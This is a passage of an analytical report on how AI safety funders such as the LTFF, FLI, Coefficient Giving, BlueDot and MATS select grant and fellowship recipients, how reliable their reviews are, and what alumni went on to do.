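The engineer loses most from a single rule. If the engineer lived in Kenya, BlueDot could pay, and the engineer would have another large programme to try if CDTF refused. The funded student loses little, because the stipend already pays for the doctorate. The fairness student can find support from funders concerned with civil rights or the social effects of technology, so a refusal here needn't end the research. But a student who wants to combine fairness with catastrophic risk has to explain the connection to funders that specialise in only one.

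Two funders might support the biologist, but their rules would lead her to different plans. CDTF would pay for a master's degree or might let her keep some part-time work. BlueDot would expect her to leave her job and propose something more direct than a degree.

### Who receives the awards

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes the names of its fellows and a university for nearly all of them. The following count includes the fellows from its two PhD programmes and the four people named in its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*. It uses the institutions FLI lists, so Jin appears under Toronto, where she now works.

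| Fellowship | United States | United Kingdom | Elsewhere | No university given | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical PhD | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Technical postdoctoral | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| US-China governance PhD | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 13 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 24 |

Of the 23 fellows with a listed institution, 20 are at American or British universities, including seven at the University of California, Berkeley. No fellow has a listed university in Asia, Africa or Latin America, and none of the five US-China fellows is at a Chinese one. A university's location is a poor guide to nationality, however, because Berkeley and Cambridge recruit doctoral students from all over the world.

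The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had no formal rules on location for its technical fellowships, so such rules can't explain this concentration. The need for a suitable supervisor probably explains part of it. FLI suggests that applicants look for one in its *AI Existential Safety Community*, a list of researchers who have applied to join. It also invites professors to join if they want funding for students and postdoctoral researchers in this area. A student whose professor is already a member therefore has a suitable supervisor nearby and a good chance of hearing about the award.

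University offices also publicize fellowships. Harvard put FLI's postdoctoral fellowship on its list of research funding, and the University of California, Santa Barbara, advertised the Open Phil AI Fellowship to its graduate students. Websites such as Opportunity Desk reach people in many countries, but only those who look for them or already follow them. An engineer outside a university may never see an announcement that every doctoral student in a department receives by email.

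Removing a formal barrier may achieve little if few people know about a programme. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 suitable people. In both, one in five of those who hear about a grant applies, and one in ten applicants succeeds. In the first country, half the suitable people hear about it, so ten get grants. In the second, only 5 per cent hear about it, and nobody gets a grant because payments there are banned. Lifting the ban would add one recipient. Publicising the grant as widely as in the first country would add nobody while the ban remained, but doing both would bring the number to ten.

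To measure the two effects separately, researchers would need to know where applicants live as well as where recipients do. If few people apply from a country, the cause is probably poor publicity or people ruling themselves out. If many apply but few succeed, the cause is more likely to be the selection process or a requirement such as finding a supervisor. The funders' published records don't allow this comparison. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for instance, announced how many applications it had received but not how many came from each country.

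The LTFF's records cover far more people than FLI's, but they are no better for this purpose. The LTFF's April 2023 list gives each grant's purpose, amount and date, but has no column for country, university or gender. A few descriptions mention a place, such as Buenos Aires or Canada. Another 52 recipients, about one in six, asked the fund not to publish a report on their grants.

Gender is just as hard to study. Coefficient Giving especially encourages women and people of colour to apply to CDTF, but it doesn't publish how many apply or succeed. FLI's lists don't state gender, and guessing it from 24 names would be unreliable. A funder whose recipients were 20 per cent women would need to reach more women if they also made up 20 per cent of applicants, but would need to re-examine how it chooses if they made up 40 per cent.

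## How applications are judged

Assessors of CDTF applications have little more than 500 words and a CV to judge someone they may never have heard of. They have to decide whether the applicant could make a substantial contribution and has thought critically about how to do it. Coefficient Giving accepts that the applicant's plan may be unlikely to work. It has no fixed number of places and intends to fund everyone above its funding bar, the lowest expected value at which it will make a grant. Applicants can't tell how high the bar is, because Coefficient Giving doesn't publish it or the share of applicants who clear it.

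BlueDot Impact, which puts more weight on past work, first checks that the applicant has asked for the right kind of grant. If applicants have not yet worked on AI safety or biosecurity, it considers comparable achievements in other fields. Its staff seek outside opinions only when these could change the decision, and use the interview to resolve any remaining doubts. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which relies partly on guesses, estimated that in mid-2026 BlueDot had about one full-time person working on grants, while Coefficient Giving had 70 working on AI safety.

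### Scores and acceptance rates at the LTFF

According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, one manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average exceeded its bar, which ranged from 2.0 to 2.9 depending on the period. Managers mainly tried to judge whether an application would clear the bar, and took less care over the scores of obvious successes and failures. A score of 4 therefore didn't mean that a manager considered a grant twice as valuable as one scored 2.

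At the Long-Term Future Fund, usually only one manager looked closely at an application before the chair checked the decision, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), which Asya Bergal wrote when she stepped down as chair. Most managers worked three to ten hours a week for the fund. If all nine managers in mid-2023 worked those hours, together they had 1.3 to 4.3 hours for each of the 90 applications that arrived in a typical month, including time for emails and administration.

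Between January 2022 and April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4 per cent of applications, according to Bergal and colleagues. It accepted 50 per cent of those it didn't reject at first glance, which implies that managers turned down about a quarter of all applications without a full evaluation. The median reply took 29 days, but the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 because a few people waited far longer. One applicant commented under *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* that they had emailed twice in four months and heard nothing. A manager apologised for missing the emails.

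Other open calls were harder to get into. The grants programme run by Astral Codex Ten, a popular blog, turned down some good ideas because its evaluators couldn't examine them closely enough to feel comfortable (*ACX Grants Results 2025*, 2025). AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, shortlisted 101 proposals in the first round of its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended.

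| Call | Applications | Grants | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, early 2019 | almost 100 | 23 | about 23% |
| LTFF, 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% |
| LTFF, March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6% |
| Alignment Project, first round | over 800 | 60 | under 8% |

The 30 per cent is lower than the 37.4 per cent that Bergal and colleagues give, probably because some of the 878 applicants were still waiting for a decision.

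Linchuan Zhang, one of the managers, described a typical borderline applicant. A student or recent graduate of a leading university wants 6 to 12 months of funding for a research project. The applicant's mentor is excited about the project, but the managers aren't. The applicant has joined a reading group or attended a conference, and is clearly above average but hasn't done anything exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score between 2.0 and 2.5, so the same person could succeed one year and fail the next.

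### The S-process

Lightcone Commons, where the LTFF's managers are spending most of the fund's remaining money, uses the S-process rather than a single funding threshold. The method was first developed for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Each evaluator ranks projects and says how much money each should get before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Funders can make such a list themselves or rank the evaluators they trust. A funder might follow one evaluator until that evaluator's remaining recommendations look no better than a second evaluator's, then divide further money between the two. Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons* that funders who want the same project share its cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the amount that both are willing to pay.

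Suppose an applicant asks for $60,000 to retrain for a year. Funder X has $4 million to give away and follows an evaluator who thinks the applicant should get $40,000. Funder Y has $1 million and would pay the full $60,000.

| Part of the grant | Funder X pays | Funder Y pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $40,000 | $32,000 | $8,000 |
| Next $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Total | $32,000 | $28,000 |

If Y drops out, X pays $40,000 and the applicant is $20,000 short. Y could also cheat by showing no interest, letting X pay the first $40,000, and then privately sending the applicant $20,000, which would save Y $8,000. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, concedes that people can game the system to some extent but says the others would notice.

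Mowshowitz has evaluated projects in four of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds. In 2026 he and his colleagues each had a nominal 30 hours to consider over 200 applications, or about nine minutes per application. He spent more than 30 hours and still felt short of time. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their field. That should improve the evaluations they do write, but an unusual application may get no evaluation beyond the initial screening.

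Small applications are also at a disadvantage because evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money they direct. The applicant in the example is worth $1,200 to them, while an organisation that gets $2 million is worth $40,000. A conscientious evaluator may ignore this, but the fee does nothing to encourage hours of work on one person's career plan. To address this, Habryka proposes letting funders give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If the applicant later gets money in the main round, that money first repays the budget.

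The S-process also makes it easier to fund someone who divides opinion, because one enthusiastic evaluator backed by a funder is enough and nobody has a veto. At the LTFF, a low score from a second manager could get such an application rejected. Some managers had disliked the fund's earlier voting system for the same reason. Habryka said in a discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) grants that the system favoured projects everyone thought vaguely good and nobody was excited about. The managers then tried giving each of them more discretion, but this only added one grant to the list and removed another. However, the same managers were choosing, and they had already discussed the applications at length, so a different group might have chosen very differently.

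### Would another assessor choose the same people?

None of these funders has published a test of how well its reviewers agree, but researchers have studied reviewer agreement extensively at public research funders. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, so a value of 1 would mean that reviewers always agreed. Reliability was between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review, and between 0.50 and 0.65 for the average of the three to five reviews that an application typically received. Both ranges are below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good.

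If one reader has reliability r, the average of k independent readers has reliability

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The table below uses r = 0.25, near the middle of the Norwegian range. It also shows the estimated overlap, the share of one panel's choices that a second panel of the same size would repeat. Assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that each panel funds half the applications, as the LTFF did after its initial rejections, the overlap is 1/2 + arcsin(R)/π, with the angle in radians.

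| Readers per application | Reliability | Choices a second panel would repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 77% |

Random selection would give an overlap of 50 per cent, so a single reader would do only slightly better than chance. The LTFF's managers may have been more consistent than Norwegian reviewers, since they could question applicants and consult each other, or less consistent, since they worked without detailed criteria and had already removed the worst applications, which are the easiest to agree on.

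Reviewers with more expertise don't necessarily agree more. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15 per cent more disagreement among reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject, though some of them may have spotted real problems that others missed. Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5 per cent, because most of it came from how individual reviewers reacted to particular applications. Reviewers who had to examine applications in depth disagreed slightly less.

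Other studies are more encouraging. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers in a large European programme, even before they met to discuss their scores. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several of the worst results came from narrow samples, such as the top 18 per cent of applications, and that reliability reached 0.6 or more across the full range. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* shows why the range matters, since pairs of reviewers agreed about 81 per cent of the time on whether a weaker application deserved funding, but only about a third of the time on the highest-scoring ones.

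Reviewers are fairly good at recognising weak applications but poor at choosing among good ones, so the LTFF's quick rejections were probably its most reliable decisions. Narrowly missing the bar is weak evidence about an applicant's ability, and someone who does so has good reason to apply elsewhere.

### Do scores predict good work?

Reviewers who agree with one another can still be wrong about which projects will be productive. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis of 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 19 per cent fewer high-impact publications. But a reanalysis, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), found that nearly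 all of this association came from the top 2 per cent of scores. Across the top 20 per cent as a whole, the more productive of two projects had the better score 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The NIH usually stops funding between the top 10 and top 20 per cent, where scores predict least. A funder that accepts over a third of applicants, as the LTFF did, has less need for fine distinctions than a PhD fellowship that takes one in twenty. Applicants to an open form also probably differ more in ability than established medical researchers do, which makes them easier to sort. But a CDTF assessor has to predict a whole career from a page of writing, whereas NIH reviewers assess a detailed plan from someone with a record of research. Citations would also measure little of what these funders want, since a recipient who goes to work in government may never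 publish.

Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss partial lotteries as a response to unreliable review. A funder could accept the outstanding applicants, reject the weak ones and draw lots among the rest. This would save time on decisions that assessors make little better than chance. A lottery makes less sense if assessors know something useful about the middle group that isn't in the applications, and the LTFF's managers believed they often did.

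### People the funders already know

In 2019 Habryka listed his reasons for rejecting applications. One was that sometimes the plan looked good, but he couldn't assess the person without spending time he didn't have. He said this was probably why the grants leaned towards people the managers had dealt with before. One reader replied that living near a grantmaker, or happening to know one, shouldn't be a key factor in getting a grant.

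Habryka said he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 recipients he wrote about. Recommendations from people he trusted mattered more, as did good judgement shown in public, such as in online discussions. But for the large majority of applications, somebody on the team had at least a second-hand connection to the applicant. A commenter on *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest* had applied without references because they knew few people in the research community, and was turned down. They admitted they had put little effort into the application and hadn't much needed the money, so the missing references may not have been decisive.

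Written applications also put newcomers at a disadvantage. An outsider may need half of a 250-word proposal to explain an idea that an insider can name in three words, and may still seem less deeply engaged.

The funders' best argument for relying on personal references is that a 23-year-old's public record reveals very little. A former supervisor knows whether an applicant finishes things, takes criticism and works well alone, which a CV doesn't show. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report, Habryka also argued that insiders are cheaper to help. He recommended $30,000 for Tegan McCaslin, a researcher who had recently left an AI forecasting group, partly because an equally skilled outsider would need a few years to understand the community and show that people could trust them. This is reasonable for one grant, but as a general policy it keeps outsiders out, because they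 need money to support themselves during those years.

Alexander Turner's first LTFF grant shows how references can help an applicant whose research a manager doubts. Turner was a doctoral student who had reviewed mathematics textbooks online and published his own ideas early. Habryka admired this but thought Turner's line of research was unlikely to solve the central problems. He wrote that he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not as much as $30,000, without the enthusiasm of researchers he trusted. By 2023 he still disagreed with Turner's direction, but he counted the fund's grants to Turner among its best of recent years. Habryka was judging his own decisions, though he had little reason to flatter research he disagreed with.

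References from a small field have a statistical weakness too, because the formula above assumes independent readers. If three managers all rely on the same well-known researcher's opinion, they are closer to one reader than to three, and they will agree with each other whether or not the researcher is right. Funders also have good reason to avoid dishonest people, but private information can count against applicants who never learn of it and so can't respond. Zhang listed rumours of untrustworthy behaviour among the things that would lower his view of a borderline applicant, even if they weren't serious enough for a formal investigation.

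Judging people instead of plans may bring in other biases. When reviewers at Canada's national health research funder concentrated on the scientist, 13.9 per cent of men's applications succeeded, compared with 9.2 per cent of women's. The difference was not significant when they concentrated on the proposed research, according to Gigerenzer and colleagues. Hiding applicants' names to counter this would remove the most useful evidence about a newcomer, and in a field this small assessors would often guess who had written the proposal.

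A former LTFF manager wrote in a comment on Bergal's *Reflections* that they had decided not to return partly because they were uneasy about moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. They also suggested hiring managers with more time and less expertise. That would address the reason Habryka gave in 2019, since a manager with more time can interview a stranger or set a short task. A funder can also start by giving a stranger a small grant and looking at the results. BlueDot's rapid grants allow this, and on average nearly twenty of them cost as much as one career transition grant.

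## What recipients went on to do

Assessors try to predict careers, so their judgement can be checked against what the people they chose did next. The best records come from training programmes such as MATS, which survey their alumni. For direct grants to individuals, the most useful evidence is an outside review of LTFF grants made in 2018 and 2019. Records of the PhD fellowships cover how they began well, but are poor on how they ended.

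### The doctoral fellows

Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) supported 51 doctoral students between them. The Open Phil AI Fellowship had 41 fellows and the Buterin fellowship has had 15, with five people in both. As of December 2026, the funders' lists don't show where most of them work. Open Philanthropy described each fellow at the time of selection, and FLI still gives only a university for 14 of its 15. Counting how many fellows work in universities, companies, non-profits or government would therefore require checking each person's website or employer.

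The best-known of the 41 recipients have had very different careers. Noam Brown, from the first class, joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on models that reason at length before they answer. Aidan Gomez, from the second, co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Dan Hendrycks, chosen in 2020, co-founded the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Adam Gleave and Zhijing Jin were both in the last class; Gleave founded FAR.AI, and Jin became a professor in Toronto. But prominent people are the easiest to trace, so these five are a poor guide to the other 36.

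Judging by their profiles, nine of the 41 fellows had worked or trained at Google, DeepMind, Facebook, OpenAI or Amazon before they received any money. Chris Maddison was a research scientist at DeepMind when Open Philanthropy chose him in 2018, and had been a founding member of the team behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. If a fellow with this background later takes a company job, he is continuing in the same line of work.

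It is also too early to classify the newest fellows. Three members of Open Philanthropy's 2022 class were about to start their doctorates, and Open Philanthropy noted that a fourth, Cassidy Laidlaw, was deferring his fellowship until 2023. A student who started in 2022 and takes five years will finish in 2027. The seven Buterin fellows chosen since 2023 may well be studying too. Counting all these people under "university" would group students who haven't yet chosen a career with professors.

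FLI says its fellows have joined leading institutions, but names only the one Jin joined. It lists 15 papers as results of the programme. Eleven come from Jin's lab, and Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen, Usman Anwar or Yawen Duan contributed to each of the other four. Casper, Chen and Anwar all worked on a survey of the problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Ten fellows don't appear on the list, but they may have published plenty, since it includes almost nothing after 2023 from outside Jin's lab.

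### An outside review of 23 LTFF grants

The researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed the LTFF's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), after recipients had about two years to produce something. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and graded the other 23.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
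| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
| Worse than hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,667 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,667 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $47,983 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $34,941 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48 per cent) did at least as well as expected, or 65 per cent of the 17 that Sempere could judge. These 11 grants received 41 per cent of the money, which is closer to the success rate of 30 to 40 per cent that Sempere described.

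The success rate depends heavily on how the six grants with little information turned out. It stays at 48 per cent if they all failed and rises to 74 per cent if they all succeeded. Measured by money, the range is wider, from 41 to 76 per cent, because these grants were larger on average than the others. Adding the five grants that Sempere left out widens the range by number of grants to between 39 and 79 per cent.

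He deliberately used a quick method, searching Google, the EA Forum and LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, and doing most of the work without consulting others. At first he took a lack of results online as a sign of failure. When he followed up some of these cases, he found that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. This suggests that some of the six did better than they appeared to, but the number is unknown.

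"Expected" is a loose standard too. Sempere asked whether each grant had achieved the purpose the fund gave for it, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. A modest project that met a modest aim could get the same grade as a project that did a hundred times as much good. A funder that counts on a few huge successes needs to know how large the best results were. Sempere's categories don't record this, even though one grant could account for nearly all the value in the table.

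Sempere published only two of his assessments, partly because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. One covered Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this better than expected, but noted that nobody knew whether the viewers included future researchers or donors.

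The other was a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow. According to Matyuhin, the money kept it open until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved online, with about 100 to 120 registrations a week. Sempere rated the grant as meeting expectations, but he relied mainly on Matyuhin's account and couldn't read the centre's website, which was in Russian.

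The review is hard to use for judging early-career funding, mainly because neither grant paid for anyone's education. The set mixed individual researchers with conferences, community projects and organisations, and only one grant was mainly for building skills. Individuals did better than organisations, but the set included few organisations. People who had already done the kind of work they proposed also did noticeably better, which is awkward for a funder of career changers, whose applicants are by definition trying something new.

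The 23 grants date from the LTFF's early years and make up less than 3 per cent of the at least 820 it eventually made. By 2022 the fund was paying for far more study and independent research. The review shows what an outside check can achieve with few resources, but its success rate shouldn't be applied to those later grants.

### People who received shorter grants

Some recipients have had support from more than one grant or programme. Marius Hobbhahn received an LTFF grant in 2022 to do safety research alongside his doctorate. Asya Bergal, who now works on field-building at Coefficient Giving, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that Hobbhahn then paused the doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023 and went on to found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He still runs Apollo. Gabriel Mukobi had support from both the LTFF, which helped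 pay for his master's degree, and ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists him as a member of the US AI Safety Institute.

Coefficient Giving profiles four CDTF recipients. One went to a government institute, one to a biosecurity organisation, and two stayed close to universities. These are only four cases, and Coefficient Giving chose them, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

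BlueDot's totals for its career transition grants measure only its spending. It could use recipients' final reports to track their careers, and it has already followed up the people on one of its courses. For BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, staff first used application forms to estimate that 18 of the 342 people accepted, or 5 per cent, were already working on AI safety. They then searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for evidence of what alumni did later. The first estimate matters because a programme that recruits people already in the field will have alumni in the field even if it has no effect on their careers.

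The Transformative AI Fund opened only this year. Readers can learn little about recipients' careers from its first quarterly report, because someone who received six months of funding over the summer may not have finished yet.

### Alumni of MATS and similar programmes

For *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people answered, a response rate of 46 per cent. Of those, 49 per cent were working or interning in AI alignment or in control, which aims to limit the damage if an AI system misbehaves. Another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4 per cent) was working on capabilities, meaning efforts to make AI more powerful.

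The 78 per cent of respondents who worked in alignment amount to 56 people. The true share could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the roughly 85 people who didn't answer worked in the field, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but people who have left a field are less likely to answer a survey about it, so 78 per cent is probably too high.

The 78 per cent figure also includes both people with permanent jobs and independent researchers, who may live on grants or savings. Nearly three in eight of the people counted were independent researchers. Some alumni had trouble finding more secure work. One had applied for years to any safety job that fitted their constraints, and now found living on short grants too stressful.

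Employment soon after a programme is clearer for a later group, the 36 people who took part in a four-month extension of MATS in the spring and summer of 2024. About five months later, 61 per cent worked full-time in AI safety and 17 per cent had no job, according to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. That is 22 people and six people, if the percentages cover the whole group. Three-quarters had published their research in some form, such as an academic paper, a forum post or computer code. MATS had kept these people on for extra months of research, so its other participants may have found work more slowly.

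MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. It doesn't say how many people it asked, and it warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. In the table, between 83 and 100 per cent of each cohort work at an AI safety organisation, but the written summary gives 50 to 80 per cent or more. The table also has a column for "frontier labs", which shows 100 per cent for the latest cohort, next to 94 per cent at safety organisations. MATS doesn't explain how almost everyone could be at both, so the column can't be used to estimate how many alumni work at the leading AI companies.

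In the same survey, 17 of 20 people from the three oldest cohorts had published something since MATS, compared with 12 of 33 from the two newest. Research takes time to publish, so a programme that grows quickly will look less productive each year even if its newer participants are just as good.

In August 2026, *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* reported that MATS had 631 alumni and that 75 per cent of those who graduated before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. *Apply to MATS 9.0* had reported 80 per cent for those who graduated before 2025. The drop could mean that some older alumni have left the field, or that the 2025 graduates, who have had less time to find jobs, are less likely to work in it. If there were as many 2025 graduates as earlier ones, and none of the earlier ones had left the field, 70 per cent of the 2025 graduates would be working in it. Both announcements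 say that about 10 per cent of alumni have co-founded safety start-ups that are still active.

In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay compared nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and ERA, using 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had taken part. He estimated that about 80 per cent still worked in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. He extracted the data with AI tools, used his own judgement rather than a formal definition to decide what counted, and describes the result as a rough indication.

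Clay's sample probably overstates the programmes' success. He thinks the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni. He found 218 people from MATS, for example, when it had about 450. Someone who now works in finance has little reason to keep a safety fellowship on their profile, although some senior safety researchers may have removed theirs too. The data also include people who were still on a fellowship, and whose only work in the field was what the programme was paying them to do.

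| Source | People counted | In AI safety | At AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 of about 157 | 78% | Safety staff not separated; 1.4% in capabilities work |
| MATS survey, 2025 | 123, number asked not given | 50–80% or more in the text, higher in the table | No usable figure |
| MATS, August 2026 | Alumni who graduated before 2026 | 75% | Not given |
| Clay | 647 profiles, a third to a half of alumni | About 80% | About 4.5%, excluding safety teams |

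Clay also counted how many people went from one programme to another. About 11 per cent took another fellowship after the one he had recorded, and 12 per cent had taken one before. The share who went on to another was 20 per cent at ERA and 7 per cent at MATS. Clay found this inefficient, though a second fellowship may make sense for someone who needs six months of training rather than three. If two programmes both count the same person as a success, their combined total will overstate how many researchers the field has gained.

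Other organisations report results mainly through examples. Open Philanthropy, reviewing its work in 2024, mentioned a recent MATS graduate who had won a best paper award at a leading AI conference. Of its more than 200 fellows, ERA names 27, chosen because they work on reducing the risks of advanced AI. Four are at government AI institutes in Britain or the United States, and most of the others are at think tanks and non-profits. Such lists also go out of date. ERA's list places Claire Dennis at GovAI, but according to ERA's own profile of her, she now works on AI governance at Microsoft.

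### How to count a job at an AI company

Whether Dennis's move to Microsoft counts as a success depends on how one judges jobs at AI companies. Bergal counts people on company safety teams as successes. Her examples of people doing high-impact work include Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI. She groups Anthropic's safety teams with non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR, which study the risks of advanced AI. FLI's pledge about later jobs reflects the opposite view, that joining certain AI companies does net harm even on a safety team.

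The same person can count as a gain for one funder and a loss for the other. One MATS alumnus was about to pause a doctorate to join an Anthropic team that works on "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. The alumnus expected the work to inform safety policies at Anthropic and elsewhere, and also wanted experience and savings. Bergal would presumably see this move as a gain, while FLI would say that strengthening a company in a dangerous race does more harm than the research does good.

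The following example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose that 40 of a programme's 100 alumni do safety work outside the AI companies, 25 are on safety teams inside them, 10 do other work at those companies, and 25 have left the field. Suppose also that each harmful job cancels out one useful job.

| Way of counting | Useful jobs | Harmful jobs | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety work is useful; other company jobs are neutral | 65 | 0 | 65 |
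| All safety work is useful; other company jobs are harmful | 65 | 10 | 55 |
| Only safety work outside companies is useful; all company jobs are harmful | 40 | 35 | 5 |

The last row is the closest to FLI's view, although FLI doesn't quantify the harm or object to every AI company. If the harm from each company job were over 14 per cent greater than the good from each safety job outside the companies, the programme would do more harm than good overall. It would look like a great success on either of the other counts.

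The first two rows simplify Bergal's view. She argues that many of the people larger safety organisations are now hiring, including some on Anthropic's safety teams, would achieve more by starting or joining organisations that bring others into the field. By that standard, a safety job may be a good outcome but not the best one available. A contributor quoted in *Survey of AI safety* (2026) says that most AI safety fellowships serve as internship programmes for the AI companies. The contributor did not object to this, but wanted the field to do more to attract experienced people who could lead organisations. Clay found that most alumni in the field work at non-profits, which suggests that the description is exaggerated, at least for the nine programmes he studied.

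MATS has also faced a harsher criticism, that it trains people who end up making AI more powerful. Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, called this a real and important concern in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023). A common defence is that the safety field is so small that adding the same number of people to both fields increases safety's share. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a programme that sends 500 people to each increases capabilities staff by 5 per cent and safety staff by 50 per cent, which changes the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1.

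This argument works if what matters is safety's share of the total effort. But if the danger comes mainly from how fast AI advances, 500 more capabilities researchers could leave everyone with less time, and a larger share for safety wouldn't make up for it. Some critics also doubt that safety and capabilities research can be cleanly separated, since research that makes today's models more obedient also makes them more useful and profitable. They would ask whether an alumnus's safety research is likely to work on much more capable systems, which can't be judged from a job title.

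MATS staff have put the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to alumni in capabilities jobs at 8 to 1, much better than one to one. With 75 per cent of alumni in safety or security, that would mean about 9 per cent work on capabilities, several times the share in the 2024 survey. This is only a rough estimate, because the ratio and the percentage may not refer to the same group. If the ratio came from looking up people's jobs, that could explain why the estimate is higher than the survey's figure, since alumni who had moved into capabilities might not have wanted to tell a safety programme.

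The survey answers also show how hard it is to sort jobs into alignment and capabilities. MATS asked alumni to categorise their own work, and most of those on company safety teams chose alignment. Some chose capabilities as well. Three people who had finished the programme chose capabilities, though two of them answered too late for the main results. According to their answers quoted in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, one was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of building a language model, and another also worked at Anthropic. The third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which many funders would count as safety work.

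Anyone who shares FLI's view can't recalculate these results. The 2024 survey combines company safety teams with non-profits, while Clay's 4.5 per cent, about 30 people, excludes those teams. The MATS 9.0 announcement gives a total of more than 200 alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute, RAND and several other organisations, but doesn't break the total down by organisation. Those alumni were up to 44 per cent of everyone MATS had trained, and companies could employ most of them or only a small share.

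If programmes published the number of alumni at each employer, divided into safety and other work, each funder could apply its own standard to jobs at companies. MATS has said that most alumni's employers are public knowledge. The numbers would also need dates, because people change jobs. Nanda took a job at Anthropic before he joined Google DeepMind, and Dennis was at GovAI before Microsoft. A researcher who spends four years at a non-profit and then joins a company would count as a success in one year's survey and, by FLI's standard, as a failure in the next, even though the four years of work had not changed.

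## How much of this the funding caused

Three-quarters of MATS's earlier graduates work in AI safety, but some of them would have entered the field without MATS. Funders choose applicants who are already able, interested and making progress, and such people often do well even without help. Marius Hobbhahn had spent years studying computer science and machine learning to prepare for AI safety work before the LTFF funded him.

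The effect of a grant on somebody's career is the difference between two chances:

effect = p₁ − p₀

p₁ is the applicant's chance of entering the field with the grant, and p₀ is the chance without it. Counting successful recipients measures only p₁. Nobody can observe p₀ for someone who took the grant, so evaluators have to estimate this counterfactual from the recipient's own guess or from similar people who got no grant.

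The applicants below are invented.

| Applicant | Chance of entering without a grant | Chance with a grant | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star graduate with several offers | 85% | 95% | 10 points |
| Capable engineer with few savings | 30% | 65% | 35 points |
| Beginner with a vague plan | 5% | 15% | 10 points |

If a funder gives grants to ten people like the graduate, nine or ten will enter the field, but only one because of the grant. If it gives them to ten people like the engineer, six or seven will enter, three or four of them because of the grant. A funder that judged itself by the share of its grantees who enter the field would prefer the graduates and add less than a third as many people. Coefficient Giving's additionality test would exclude the graduate only if one of the offers came with equivalent funding.

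### Recipients' own estimates

Bryce Cai had already decided that AI safety was among the most pressing problems he could work on before he received his CDTF grant. The grant covered his living expenses and a week's visit to Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. He told Coefficient Giving that the money "took a large weight off [his] back", and estimated that he would still have moved into AI safety without it, but several months later.

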